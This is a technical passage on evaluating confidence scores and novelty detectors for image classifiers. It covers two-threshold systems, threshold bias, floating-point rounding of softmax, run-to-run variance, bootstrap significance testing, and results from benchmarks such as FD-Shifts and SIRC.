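- RegMixup blends pairs of training images.
- RegPixMix mixes training images with pictures of textures.
- F-SAM is an optimiser that favours solutions where small changes to the network's weights matter little.
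- A running average of the weights replaces their final values.

On CIFAR-100, SURE+ raises accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With the softmax baseline as both scores, DS-AURC × 1000 falls from 202 to 173 on near novel inputs and from 368 to 314 on far ones. For near inputs, this improvement is far bigger than any from adding a second score to the ordinary network. Higher accuracy accounts for only part of the gain, since the outlier AUROC also rises, from 80.8% to 82.1% on near inputs and from 79.3% to 83.0% on far ones.

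Most of the gain on the far datasets comes from RegPixMix. Before Li and colleagues added it, the recipe's far DS-AURC was 368, no better than with ordinary training. One of the four far datasets consists of textures, and we can't tell from the published averages whether training on texture pictures helped mainly on that dataset.

On ImageNet, with a larger pretrained network, SURE+ has the best far results whichever novelty score is paired with the softmax baseline. It is not always best on near inputs. With the Mahalanobis detector, SURE+ gets 154.6, while PixMix, an older augmentation method, gets 139.8, the lowest near value for any training method and pair of scores. Adding ReAct to the ordinarily trained network lowers the near value from 168 to 146, more than switching to SURE+ and using the softmax baseline alone, which lowers it to 156.

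### Thresholds chosen on the test labels

Both measures pick their thresholds using the failure labels of the test inputs. If one threshold is low enough for every input to pass, the system depends only on the other score, so the possible threshold pairs include every single-score system. Two thresholds therefore can't do worse than one on the test inputs, and even a second score made of random numbers couldn't lower the DS-F1. This follows from choosing the best of a larger set and doesn't guarantee the same for new inputs, though Li and colleagues present it as a performance guarantee.

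Keeping the lowest risk in each bin, as the program does, lowers AURC slightly even when the second score adds no information. Pairing the softmax baseline with itself creates no new systems, because passing two thresholds on one score is the same as passing the higher one. Its AURC × 1000 on CIFAR-100 still falls from 202.59 to 202.38 on near inputs and from 368.07 to 367.56 on far ones. This gives only a rough idea of the effect of selection, because a different second score offers many more combinations, and so more chances that one has a low risk by luck. Pairing the softmax baseline with random numbers would measure that effect, but the paper doesn't include this control. Without it, a near gain of one or two points on CIFAR-100 is hard to interpret. The far gain of 55 points over the softmax baseline is probably too large to be luck.

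The guarantee also fails in one of the paper's tables. The acceptance rule treats the two scores identically, so exchanging their roles should change nothing. With the novelty detector ViM as the novelty score and the softmax baseline as the correctness score, the near DS-AURC is 198. Exchanging the roles raises it to 673, far above the 203 of the softmax baseline alone. Under the paper's definition, this difference can only come from how the program searched for thresholds, although Li and colleagues conclude that novelty detectors make poor correctness scores. The search may have covered only values between 0 and 1 for the correctness score, which would suit probabilities but not ViM. If so, the main results would be unaffected, since they use softmax probabilities as the correctness score.

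A fairer test chooses the thresholds on one set of labelled inputs and applies them to another. If the second score carries real information, its advantage should survive. Li and colleagues report one test of this kind, with ReAct as the novelty score. They chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images with CIFAR-10 as the novel data, then tested on CIFAR-100 with handwritten digits from MNIST:

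| Thresholds chosen on | F1 measured on | Softmax alone | ReAct alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | Validation set | 31.5 | 31.7 | 33.2 |
| Validation set | Test set | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Test set | Test set | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

With thresholds chosen in advance, two scores beat the better single score by 1.1 points, compared with 1.6 when the test labels determine the thresholds, so most of the advantage remains, at least for this pair. But the DS-F1 of 31.9 is 5.9 points higher than the system achieves with thresholds chosen in advance, a difference about five times the gain from the second score. The best softmax threshold for the pair is 0.93 on the validation set and 0.37 on the test set.

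This check covers only one pair of scores on one novel dataset, with no measure of how much the results vary between runs. Repeating it for every pair should be fairly easy, because *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) keeps its novel validation and test images separate. Li and colleagues already used novel validation images to choose the detectors' own settings.

### Coverage that counts only familiar inputs

Li and colleagues calculate coverage as the share of familiar inputs accepted, both in DS-AURC and in the single-score AURC they compare it with. In FD-Shifts, Jaeger and colleagues calculate it as the share of all inputs accepted, so the values aren't comparable. The difference also changes what improves the score.

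Take 800 correct predictions, 200 misclassified inputs and 1,000 novel ones, and two scores that both rank every correct prediction above every failure. One ranks the misclassified inputs above the novel ones, and the other does the reverse:

| Order below the correct predictions | AURC, all inputs counted in coverage | AURC, only familiar inputs counted |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified, then novel | 0.234 | 0.021 |
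| Novel, then misclassified | 0.234 | 0.116 |

Both scores are perfect for a system that should reject every failure, but one has more than five times the AURC of the other when coverage counts only familiar inputs. To reach full coverage, the system has to accept all the misclassified inputs, and the score with the higher AURC makes it accept every novel input first. This version of AURC therefore shares a defect with the outlier AUROC, since both reward ranking misclassified inputs above novel ones. DS-F1 treats the two kinds of accepted failure alike, which may partly explain why adding a second score improves it much less than it improves DS-AURC.

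### Combining two scores into one

Two scores can be combined into one that needs only one threshold. In the example with seven photographs, adding a tenth of the Energy to the softmax baseline gives the three correct predictions scores of 1.19 or more and every failure 1.08 or less. A threshold of 1.1 then separates them, and the ordinary AUGRC or pooled AUROC can evaluate the combined score.

Franc and colleagues prove that such a sum is the best possible rule for their SCOD problem if the evaluator knows the true probabilities. The system should reject an input when

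$$r + \frac{c\,t}{1-c}\,g$$

exceeds a threshold. Here $r$ is the probability that the label is wrong, $g$ is how many times more likely the input is among novel inputs than among familiar ones, and $c$ and $t$ are the cost and the acceptance limit from the SCOD formula. On a plot of $r$ against $g$, the boundary is a sloping line, whereas two separate thresholds make a right-angled corner. A corner accepts an input that only just passes both tests, while the sloping line may reject it because the two doubts add up.

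Real scores only approximate $r$ and $g$, so a corner may still work better in practice. Franc and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn a near-optimal rule from familiar data alone without assumptions about what the novel inputs look like. Their method therefore also learns from unlabelled inputs collected while the system is in use.

An earlier paper, *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023), tested a weighted sum of the softmax baseline and a score based on distances to training images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, the system had to accept 80% of familiar images and at most 21% of novel ones. The error rate among accepted familiar images was 0.676% for the softmax baseline, 0.665% for the distance score and 0.652% for the sum. The weight and threshold are chosen on the same images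 used to compute the error rate, so this small gain has the same bias as DS-F1.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, avoid that by choosing the weight using only familiar validation images. They combine the softmax baseline with a measure of how typical an image's features are of its predicted class. The combined score's excess AURC matched or beat the softmax baseline's in 382 of 385 tests on corrupted and otherwise shifted images. The method doesn't guarantee this result, so it is evidence that the second score helps, although the tests included no novel classes.

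### A system with both thresholds set in advance

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, built a system with two thresholds for recordings of brain activity, which a classifier labels normal or abnormal. The novelty score comes from a separate model trained on the recordings without their labels. They set its threshold to reject about 1% of familiar recordings, and required a calibrated softmax probability of at least 60%. Neither choice used any shifted recordings. The test combined the original recordings with copies at twice the sampling rate:

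| Rejection rule | Accuracy, originals only | Accuracy, originals and copies | Coverage, originals and copies | Accepted failures, share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 67.5% | 100% | 32.5% |
| Novelty score | 80.8% | 80.7% | 49.5% | 9.6% |
| Softmax probability | 83.8% | 69.3% | 89.2% | 27.4% |
| Both | 84.1% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 6.9% |

The last column is the generalized risk, which can be calculated from the published accuracy and coverage. Adding the softmax threshold to the novelty score reduces the risk from 9.6% to 6.9% but lowers coverage by 5.8 percentage points.

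The copies are covariate shifts, though, and the classifier still labels about 54% of them correctly, so the novelty score also rejects many correct predictions. Rejecting nearly all the copies is probably sensible, because 54% accuracy is close to guessing when there are only two labels. The copies were also easy to tell from the originals, with an AUROC of 0.99 for the novelty score. For recordings with just two channels swapped, its AUROC was 0.75, so a threshold set in the same way would accept many more of them.

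## Running the comparison and checking its result

After choosing the test sets, the measure and the share of novel inputs, an evaluator has to train the classifiers, tune the methods and decide whether the differences between the methods are real. The order matters because nobody can correct an early mistake, such as using a different training recipe for each method, from the final scores.

### Fixing the classifier and choosing the baselines

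Every method should use the same architecture and training recipe wherever possible. Otherwise a method may score best only because its developers trained a better classifier. The recipe also affects novelty detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 novelty detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained differently. The results often varied most on the kinds of novel image that researchers expect to be easiest to detect.

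Some scores can't use the shared classifier unchanged, so the evaluator should note which ones alter it. These are the main scores that Jaeger and colleagues compared in FD-Shifts:

| Research line | Confidence score | Effect on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Softmax baseline | None |
| Uncertainty estimation | Entropy of the class probabilities | None |
| Uncertainty estimation | Scores averaged over Monte Carlo dropout | Can change the predicted class |
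| Misclassification detection | ConfidNet | None |
| Selective classification | DeepGamblers | Different training objective |
| Novelty detection | Highest logit, Mahalanobis distance | None |
| Novelty detection | Learned confidence (DeVries and Taylor) | Different training objective |

An evaluation should compare a new score with methods from every line of research, not just its own. ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and the DeVries and Taylor score are technically very similar, but according to Jaeger and colleagues, nobody had compared all three before. The softmax baseline should come first because it needs no extra training, and a method that can't beat it isn't worth the extra training.

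An older method may also look weak because the evaluator has reimplemented it badly. Jaeger and colleagues checked their versions against the published results. Their DeepGamblers classifier got 4.94% of CIFAR-10 images wrong, compared with 6.12% in the original configuration. At 80% coverage, its selective risk was 0.54%, compared with 0.66% in the original. The improvement came mainly from a better classifier, but the comparison still rules out a faulty reimplementation as the reason for any poor results.

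### Tuning on familiar validation images

The evaluator should choose all settings on familiar validation images, never on the novel test sets. Methods that need example outliers should get them from separate classes, as in the benchmarks by Kim and colleagues.

In FD-Shifts, the main choices were whether to train with dropout and which reward to use for DeepGamblers. DeepGamblers treats a prediction as a bet in which the network can hold back part of its stake. A correct bet pays the stake times the reward, while the part held back keeps its value, so a low reward encourages the network to abstain. Jaeger and colleagues tried rewards of 2.2, 3, 6 and 10 on every dataset, plus 15 on iWildCam and BREEDS, and 12, 15 and 20 on CIFAR-100. The validation images led to these choices:

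| Dataset | Reward for the DeepGamblers abstention score | Dropout: DeepGamblers | Dropout: softmax baseline | Dropout: ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 6 | no | no | yes |
| BREEDS | 2.2 | yes | no | no |
| CAMELYON-17 | 2.2 | no | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | no | no | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | no | yes | yes |
| SVHN | 2.2 | yes | yes | yes |

Even scores that don't alter the classifier can therefore end up paired with different classifiers. On CIFAR-100, the classifier used with the softmax baseline was 75.1% accurate, and the one used with ConfidNet was 73.3% accurate. Tuning also covered up to seven rewards for DeepGamblers, but only the dropout choice for the softmax baseline. A paper should state how many settings it tried for each method, since a method is more likely to do well when more settings are tried.

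The validation set had only 1,000 images per dataset. A CIFAR-10 classifier gets fewer than 60 wrong, and one error at the top of the ranking adds about 7.5 to AURC × 1000, more than the entire test value of around 5. The same error adds only 1 to AUGRC × 1000. This may be why the choice of measure sometimes changed the selected setting so much. For the softmax score of DeepGamblers with Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10, selecting by AURC gave a reward of 20, while Traub and colleagues got 3 with AUGRC.

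Choosing the best point to stop training is also risky with a small validation set. ConfidNet's developers selected the best epoch (one pass through the training data) at each of three stages. Jaeger and colleagues found that results jumped from one epoch to the next and that using the last epoch worked better with their 1,000 validation images.

### Computing the softmax in 64-bit precision

A computer stores a probability with a limited number of digits, so in the usual 32-bit format a two-class softmax gives exactly 1 once the logits are about 17 apart. Logits of 20 and 0 should give a probability of 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, and logits of 30 and 0 should give 1 − 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both round to 1, so the softmax baseline gives the two predictions the same confidence score. This happens at a gap of about 37 in 64-bit format and about 8 in 16-bit format.

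Jaeger and colleagues discovered the problem when they tried to save disk space by storing logits in 16-bit format. They then found that 32 bits weren't enough either. These are the softmax baseline's results for the pretrained vision transformer on familiar CIFAR-10 images:

| Precision | Scores rounded to 1 | Misclassification AUROC | AURC × 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3% | 7.61 |
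| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.9% | 3.48 |
| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.9% | 0.95 |

The classifier's accuracy is 98.8% throughout, so the whole difference comes from losing some of the predictions' ranking by score. In 32-bit format, about 82% of the predictions share the top score, so a threshold must accept either all of them or none.

The error can also reverse a comparison. The highest logit doesn't go through the softmax, and its AUROC on the same images is 92.8%. It would beat the softmax baseline by about seven points in 32-bit format, but it loses by two in 64-bit format. For the smaller convolutional network for CIFAR-10, only 1.5% of scores round to 1 in 32-bit format, and the AUROC doesn't change. The error therefore mostly affects very confident classifiers, which are often the most accurate ones.

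The remedy is to convert the logits to 64-bit format before applying the softmax. Converting the probabilities afterwards doesn't help, because the order has already gone. Jaeger and colleagues also suggest dividing the logits by a constant first, known as temperature scaling, but with more than two classes this can change the ranking slightly. Another way is to skip the final division and rank predictions by

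$$S = \sum_{k \neq \hat{y}} e^{v_k - v_{\hat{y}}}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. The highest probability equals $1/(1+S)$, so a lower $S$ means more confidence. Computers store numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1, so the order survives even in 32-bit format.

Counting how many scores equal exactly 1 is useful whichever method the evaluator uses. The area calculation also needs to handle the remaining ties and the zero-coverage end point correctly.

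### Repeating the training

Two runs of the same recipe give different classifiers, because the starting weights and the order of the training images are random. The variation can be large. Jaeger and colleagues trained the vision transformer five times on CIFAR-100 and measured how well two scores separated correct predictions from CIFAR-10 images:

| Score | Mean AUROC of five runs | Standard deviation | Best run | Earlier published result |
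|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.1% | 7.9 | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Softmax baseline | 89.0% | 5.0 | 92.5% | 91.9% |

The earlier paper doesn't report the number of runs or the method for choosing among them. Its figures are close to those of the best run in the repeated experiment and several points higher than the averages across runs. The Mahalanobis score leads by about two points on average, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

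FD-Shifts used five training runs on most datasets, ten on CAMELYON-17 because its results were especially variable, and two on BREEDS. Two runs are too few to compare independently trained methods, because both runs of a given method would beat both runs of another by chance alone one time in six. With five runs each, all five would beat the other five by chance only once in 252.

A detector may also have random parts of its own. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) repeats its detector with five random seeds on the same three pretrained classifiers, which separates variation in the detector from variation in the classifier. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) also varies the training data, by drawing new training sets at random, retraining on each and testing on the examples left out. This captures more of the variation,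 but few groups have the computing resources to do it for a dozen methods on six datasets.

### Resampling the test set

Results also vary with the choice of test images, and an evaluator can estimate this variation without retraining by using the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws as many images as the test set contains, with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all. Repeating the draw many times and recomputing the results each time shows how much they depend on which images were in the test set. As *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) points out, the test images must have played no part in training or in choosing settings.

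For their ranking study, Traub and colleagues drew 500 resamples and averaged each score's AURC or AUGRC over the training runs before ranking. They applied a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to each pair of scores to decide which differences were significant. This tests whether the differences between two scores across the resamples favour one score more than chance would.

Thirteen scores give 156 ordered pairs, so some differences would appear significant by chance. Traub and colleagues used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/156, or about 0.0003, and relaxes the limit step by step for the others. They concluded from the resulting patterns that the rankings were stable.

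That conclusion is too strong, because the Wilcoxon test treats the resamples as independent evidence when they all come from the same images. Drawing more resamples makes almost any difference significant. Suppose method A beats method B in 60% of resamples. A sign test, which is like the Wilcoxon test but counts only wins, gives:

| Resamples | Wins for A | p-value from the sign test |
|---|---|---|
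| 50 | 30 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 120 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 300 | 0.000005 |

The last result would pass even the strictest step of Holm's correction, although no new images were added to the test. White, Rassweiler and colleagues made the same objection to p-values from computer simulations in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* (2013). In one of their examples, 8,000 simulations gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ for an effect that the researchers who ran them considered small. White and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the difference instead.

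For their procedure, Traub and colleagues cite *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* by Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021). That paper uses the bootstrap to show how much ranks vary, and separately applies significance tests to the results on individual test cases, whose number is fixed. Traub and colleagues probably tested the resamples instead because AURC and AUGRC describe a whole test set rather than one image.

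A bootstrap test can handle such measures properly. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) describes one that shifts the resampled differences to average zero, then counts how often a shifted difference is at least as large as the observed one. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) uses a close variant, which counts the resamples whose difference is more than twice the observed one. In the example above, drawing more resamples would make the p-value more precise, but it would stay at about 0.4. With 500 resamples, a p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.01.

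Even a correct bootstrap test on the images leaves out the variation between training runs, because Traub and colleagues averaged over the runs before ranking. This variation can be larger than the sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a language-model project, found that changing only the random seed produced training variation about twice the sampling error, which was ±3.4 percentage points on a 1,000-item benchmark. An evaluator can include both sources by resampling training runs as well as images, though five runs give only a rough estimate. If two scores use the same classifiers, comparing them within each run removes much of the shared variation.

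Average ranks also need careful interpretation. Traub and colleagues advise against choosing a single best score from ranks alone. They found a few cases where one score had a worse average rank than its neighbour but was significantly better by the Wilcoxon test. This can happen when a score usually wins narrowly but sometimes falls many places. Rankings are even less reliable with very small test sets. In one competition task with ten test cases, Wiesenfarth and colleagues found that each of 19 algorithms came first or joint first in at least one resample.

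### Reporting more than one number

A complete results table should give each method's accuracy, AUROC<sub>f</sub>, and AURC or AUGRC for each type of shift and for the pooled test set, along with the share of novel inputs. An overall figure can hide a serious weakness. On familiar tissue images from CAMELYON-17, the vision transformer had an AURC × 1000 (lower is better) of 0.05 with dropout softmax and 0.09 with the plain softmax baseline. On images from another hospital, it had 304 with dropout softmax and 62.5 with the baseline. Most of this reversal is due to accuracy, which fell to 60.5% for the dropout version and 83.4% for the plain one.

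Publishing accuracy, AUROC<sub>f</sub> and AUGRC together also lets readers check the arithmetic. The softmax baseline on CIFAR-10 has an accuracy of 94.35% and an AUROC<sub>f</sub> of 93.73%. Putting these values into the AUGRC formula and multiplying by 1,000 gives 4.94, and Traub and colleagues report 4.93.

The table should include at least one operating point, such as the shares of misclassified and novel inputs accepted at a threshold fixed in advance. Before setting a target, it is worth checking that the classifier could reach it. Jiang and colleagues use a simple limit:

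$$\text{Selective accuracy} \le \min\left(1, \frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{coverage}}\right)$$

A confidence score can only select among a classifier's existing predictions, so overall accuracy limits selective accuracy at a given coverage. In the FD-Shifts test that adds house numbers to CIFAR-10, overall accuracy is 24.6%, so selective accuracy at 50% coverage can't exceed about 49%, even with a perfect ranking. A different threshold, a better classifier or fewer novel inputs could change that limit.

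### Keeping calibration separate

A score is calibrated if predictions with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. Calibration is independent of how well the score ranks correct predictions above failures. A classifier that is right 75% of the time could give every prediction a confidence of 75%, and the score would be perfectly calibrated but useless for rejecting failures.

The softmax baseline for CIFAR-10 shows that calibration can get much worse while failure detection improves. On familiar images, its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.03. With house numbers as novel inputs, the error rose to 0.57, but the AUROC<sub>f</sub> improved from 93.7% to 95.8%. The probabilities for house numbers were far too high for predictions that are always wrong, but most were lower than the probabilities for correct predictions.

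Calibration matters if a doctor will read the score or a system will use it to calculate expected costs. It isn't necessary for choosing a threshold. For example, an evaluator can use validation data to set a threshold that rejects a fifth of the inputs, even if the scores are uncalibrated.

### Testing a risk guarantee

Jaeger and colleagues tested whether the guarantee for a threshold chosen this way holds on test images. They used Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, which keeps the probability of exceeding a chosen selective risk below a limit δ. They scored confidence with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 and set a target selective risk of 15%. They chose thresholds for several values of δ on the validation images, then measured the risk on familiar test images and on increasingly corrupted ones.

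On the familiar test images, the risk stayed at or very close to the target. As the corruption increased, the guarantees failed one after another, in order of δ. Stricter limits give some extra margin but don't restore the guarantee, which depends on new inputs coming from the same source as the validation images.

The test included no novel inputs, and such inputs can break the guarantee even if nothing changes on the familiar ones. Suppose a threshold accepts 800 of 1,000 familiar inputs, and 120 of those are failures, exactly 15%. If 200 novel inputs also arrive and the system accepts 60 of them, all 60 count as failures, and the selective risk rises to 180/860, or about 21%. An evaluator who promises a maximum risk should repeat the test with the novel and shifted inputs that the system is likely to receive.

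### A checklist for published tables

None of these symptoms proves a fault, but each is a reason to look at the methods section or the code.

| Symptom in the table | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Methods that change the classifier have an AUROC but no accuracy | Each method has its own set of failures, and easy ones may raise its result |
| The only novelty result is an outlier AUROC | Misclassified inputs count as cases that deserve a high score |
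| The softmax baseline is missing, or its classifier is much less accurate than the new method's | The comparison favours the new method through its training |
| The highest logit beats the softmax baseline by several points on familiar images, with a very accurate classifier | The softmax rounded many probabilities to 1 |
| A method's settings differ from one novel dataset to the next | Someone tuned it on the test sets |
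| Results have no spread, or come from the "best run" | The lead may be luck in training |
| Tiny p-values accompany differences smaller than the spread between runs | The significance test treated resamples as independent data |
| A score with few distinct values has a surprisingly low AURC | The code handles ties or the end point wrongly |
| All methods have nearly the same AUGRC on a test with mostly novel inputs | The novel share hides the differences in ranking |
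| Selective accuracy exceeds accuracy divided by coverage | Coverage leaves out novel inputs, or the calculation is wrong |

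## What unified benchmarks have found

Nearly every benchmark finds that the softmax baseline is hard to beat at catching wrong predictions, and that scores that beat it on novel inputs tend to do worse on wrong predictions. It is less clear whether any score beats it on both at once, partly because few benchmarks have tested this. Kim et al., Xia and Bouganis, and the tests of two-score systems pooled the two kinds of failure. FD-Shifts and the main studies of 2025 and 2026 scored them separately or left out novel classes.

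### Deep ensembles on a pooled test

In 2021, Kim and colleagues compared the softmax baseline with ten other methods, using a ResNet-18 network for their CIFAR benchmark and the much deeper ResNet-152 for their ImageNet benchmark. A deep ensemble came first on both, and outlier exposure came second. The ensemble averages the class probabilities of five separately trained networks and uses the highest average as its confidence score. Outlier exposure trains the network on an additional, separate set of outlier images, for which it learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes.

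These are the results for seven of the eleven methods, with AURC × 1000 (lower is better):

| Method | CIFAR: accuracy | CIFAR: pooled | CIFAR: familiar only | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: pooled | ImageNet: familiar only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 74.4% | 773 | 75 | 81.1% | 586 | 42 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.5% | 732 | 47 | 84.3% | 570 | 30 |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 740 | 94 | 83.2% | 576 | 34 |
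| Dropout softmax | 76.0% | 792 | 66 | 81.1% | 585 | 39 |
| ODIN | 74.4% | 802 | 89 | 81.1% | 590 | 45 |
| ReAct | 74.4% | 802 | 90 | 81.1% | 618 | 67 |
| Energy, fine-tuned on outliers | 68.9% | 762 | 162 | 80.8% | 625 | 74 |

Most of each pooled CIFAR figure is unavoidable because 88% of the images are novel. Even with a perfect ranking, the baseline's classifier would get about 697. The ensemble is more accurate, so its minimum is about 683. This lower minimum accounts for 14 points of the ensemble's 41-point lead over the baseline, and better ranking accounts for the other 27.

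Accuracy matters even more in the comparison with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure is 38 points above its floor of about 701, while the ensemble is 49 points above its floor. So outlier exposure ranks the CIFAR images better, and its overall score is worse only because its classifier makes more mistakes. Kim and colleagues also attribute the ensemble's lead over the methods that train on outliers to its accuracy.

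The ensemble's lead over outlier exposure is only 8 points on CIFAR and 6 on ImageNet, though. Outlier exposure's results had standard deviations of 13 and 7 over five runs, and there was only one ensemble per benchmark, so how much the ensemble's results would vary is unknown. Its lead over the softmax baseline is more reliable, at 41 and 16 points, but requires five networks.

The novelty detectors did worse than the baseline on familiar inputs, as Kim and colleagues had warned. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the image to widen the gap between familiar and novel inputs. Its familiar-only AURC rose from the baseline's 75 to 89 because of worse ranking, since its accuracy is the same. Energy did even worse on CIFAR because fine-tuning on outliers lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

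ReAct shows how a method can look good on selected novel sets. On the ImageNet benchmark, its outlier AUROC was 86.3% for photographs of places, compared with 83.3% for the baseline, and 85.5% for objects, compared with 83.1%. But on photographs of food it scored 68.2%, compared with 80.7% for the baseline, and its pooled AURC was clearly worse than the baseline's.

On CIFAR, dropout softmax has a more accurate classifier than the baseline and a better AURC on familiar images, but its pooled AURC is 19 points worse. Random noise images, which make up 30% of the test images, probably explain much of this. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, dropout softmax accepted 99.6% of the noise images and the baseline accepted 84.6%, although the baseline's figure varied greatly between runs. On the ImageNet benchmark, which has no noise images, the two methods perform about the same.

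### The softmax baseline in FD-Shifts

A year later, Jaeger and colleagues found that none of the published methods in FD-Shifts beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failure sources. The three methods with specially trained scores struggled most on datasets their developers had not tested them on. On familiar wildlife-camera images, the baseline had an AURC × 1000 of 62, compared with 143 for ConfidNet, 101 for the DeepGamblers abstention score and 96 for DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence.

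The baseline did lose some tests. On familiar tissue images, the DeepGamblers score had an AURC × 1000 of 4.1 and ConfidNet 5.0, both much better than the baseline's 10.1. The claim also covers two softmax scores, one plain and one with dropout, and neither is always better. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, dropout improved the convolutional network's result from 93 to 81 but worsened the vision transformer's from 10 to 18.

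The vision transformer matters most for current practice because it is a large pretrained network. Jaeger and colleagues used it to test Mahalanobis distance, then the best-performing novelty score in the literature. These are the AURC × 1000 values with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data:

| Test images | Softmax baseline | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
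| Sub-class shift | 70.0 | 158 |
| Novel: CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| Novel: house numbers | 456 | 470 |
| Novel: Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |

Under sub-class shift, Mahalanobis distance has more than twice the AURC of the baseline. One likely reason is that an unseen variety of a trained class lies far from the training images, so a distance score gives it low confidence even when the classifier labels it correctly.

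On CIFAR-10 images the order reverses, with Mahalanobis distance ahead of the baseline, and the relative difference is larger than it appears in the raw figures. If the two classifiers are equally accurate, about 189 of each figure is the floor, which leaves 49 for the baseline and 30 for Mahalanobis distance. But Mahalanobis distance's results varied widely between training runs in this comparison, so its lead is less secure than it looks.

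The other datasets show the same pattern. With the vision transformer, the softmax baseline beat Mahalanobis distance on all 12 tests without novel classes, but Mahalanobis distance did better on at least seven of the 11 tests with novel classes.

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that novelty detectors do best on far novel inputs and mostly lose their advantage on near ones. Their CIFAR-100 results don't fit that conclusion well. Mahalanobis distance leads on CIFAR-10, which they class as near, and trails on images of house numbers, which they class as far. Its lead on Tiny ImageNet is hard to interpret because the network had learned those classes in pretraining.

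Pretraining helped the softmax baseline mainly by reducing the number of mistakes. On familiar CIFAR-100 images, its AURC × 1000 fell from 70 with the convolutional network to 14 with the pretrained vision transformer. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 92%, but the misclassification AUROC rose only from 87% to 90%. On wildlife-camera images, the vision transformer did worse, with an AURC × 1000 of 86 against 62 for the convolutional network.

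FD-Shifts also tested an idea similar to the old distinction between ambiguity and novelty rejection. Monte Carlo dropout can be used to measure how uncertain the runs are on average (expected entropy) or how much they disagree (mutual information). In theory, expected entropy should catch ambiguous inputs and mutual information should catch novel ones. Expected entropy did generally do better on familiar images, but mutual information had no corresponding advantage on novel ones. For CIFAR-10 classifiers with house numbers as the novel inputs, mutual information had a worse AURC × 1000 (453) than expected entropy (429).

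### The same benchmark scored by AUGRC

Traub and colleagues rescored FD-Shifts by AUGRC in 2024 and again found that no score consistently beat the softmax baseline. ConfidNet again did poorly on wildlife-camera images, with an AUGRC × 1000 of 82 against the baseline's 48 (lower is better). The highest logit again had mixed results. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, it did worse than the baseline on familiar images (5.56 against 4.93) but better with Tiny ImageNet as the novel data (150 against 154).

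One part of the original conclusion looks weaker under AUGRC. Jaeger and colleagues had written that the specially trained scores struggled to beat simple baselines even on the datasets their developers had used. On CIFAR-10, this depends on the metric:

| Score on familiar CIFAR-10 images | AURC × 1000 | AUGRC × 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout softmax | 5.23 | 4.56 |
| DeepGamblers abstention score | 5.39 | 4.40 |

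The abstention score does worse by AURC because of its few very confident errors, but better by AUGRC. Traub and colleagues also added a score that the original benchmark lacked, the entropy of the class probabilities from a network trained with DeepGamblers. Its AUGRC × 1000 of 4.09 was better than that of either other score, and it tied for first by AURC. This suggests that a better training objective can help even when the confidence score is still a simple function of the softmax.

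Traub and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so there is no published AUGRC for the comparison between the softmax baseline and Mahalanobis distance. With CIFAR-10 as the novel data, the average AUROC is 89.0% for the softmax baseline and 91.1% for Mahalanobis distance. If accuracy is the same, these imply AUGRC × 1000 values of about 177 and 172, where lower is better, so Mahalanobis distance still does better.

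### SIRC on the pooled task

Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC in 2022 to keep the softmax baseline's strength on wrong predictions while improving it on novel inputs. It starts from a softmax-based score $S_1$ and adds a second score $S_2$ computed from the network's internal features:

$$\text{SIRC} = -\,(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b\,(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

The first bracket is the doubt measured by $S_1$, and the second multiplies it. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ three standard deviations below the average of $S_2$ on familiar images, and $b$ to one over the standard deviation. The doubt is therefore multiplied by only 1.05 for an image with average $S_2$, by 2 at three standard deviations below average, and by 8.4 at five.

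A prediction with a softmax probability of 0.90 has a doubt of 0.10. If its features are average, SIRC barely changes its rank. If $S_2$ is three standard deviations below average, the prediction ranks the same as one with average features and a probability of about 0.81. At five standard deviations below, the equivalent probability is about 0.20. Because $S_2$ can only multiply existing doubt, a prediction with a probability of exactly 1 stays at the top regardless of its features.

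The best version used the entropy of the class probabilities as $S_1$ and a score based on the residual as $S_2$. The residual is the part of an image's features that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. The results below are for ResNet-50 with ImageNet-200 as the familiar data, and are averaged over nine novel datasets. The pooled AUROC assumes equal numbers of familiar and novel images.

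| Score | $a_{CM}$ | $a_{CO}$ | Pooled AUROC | Wrong predictions accepted | Novel images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
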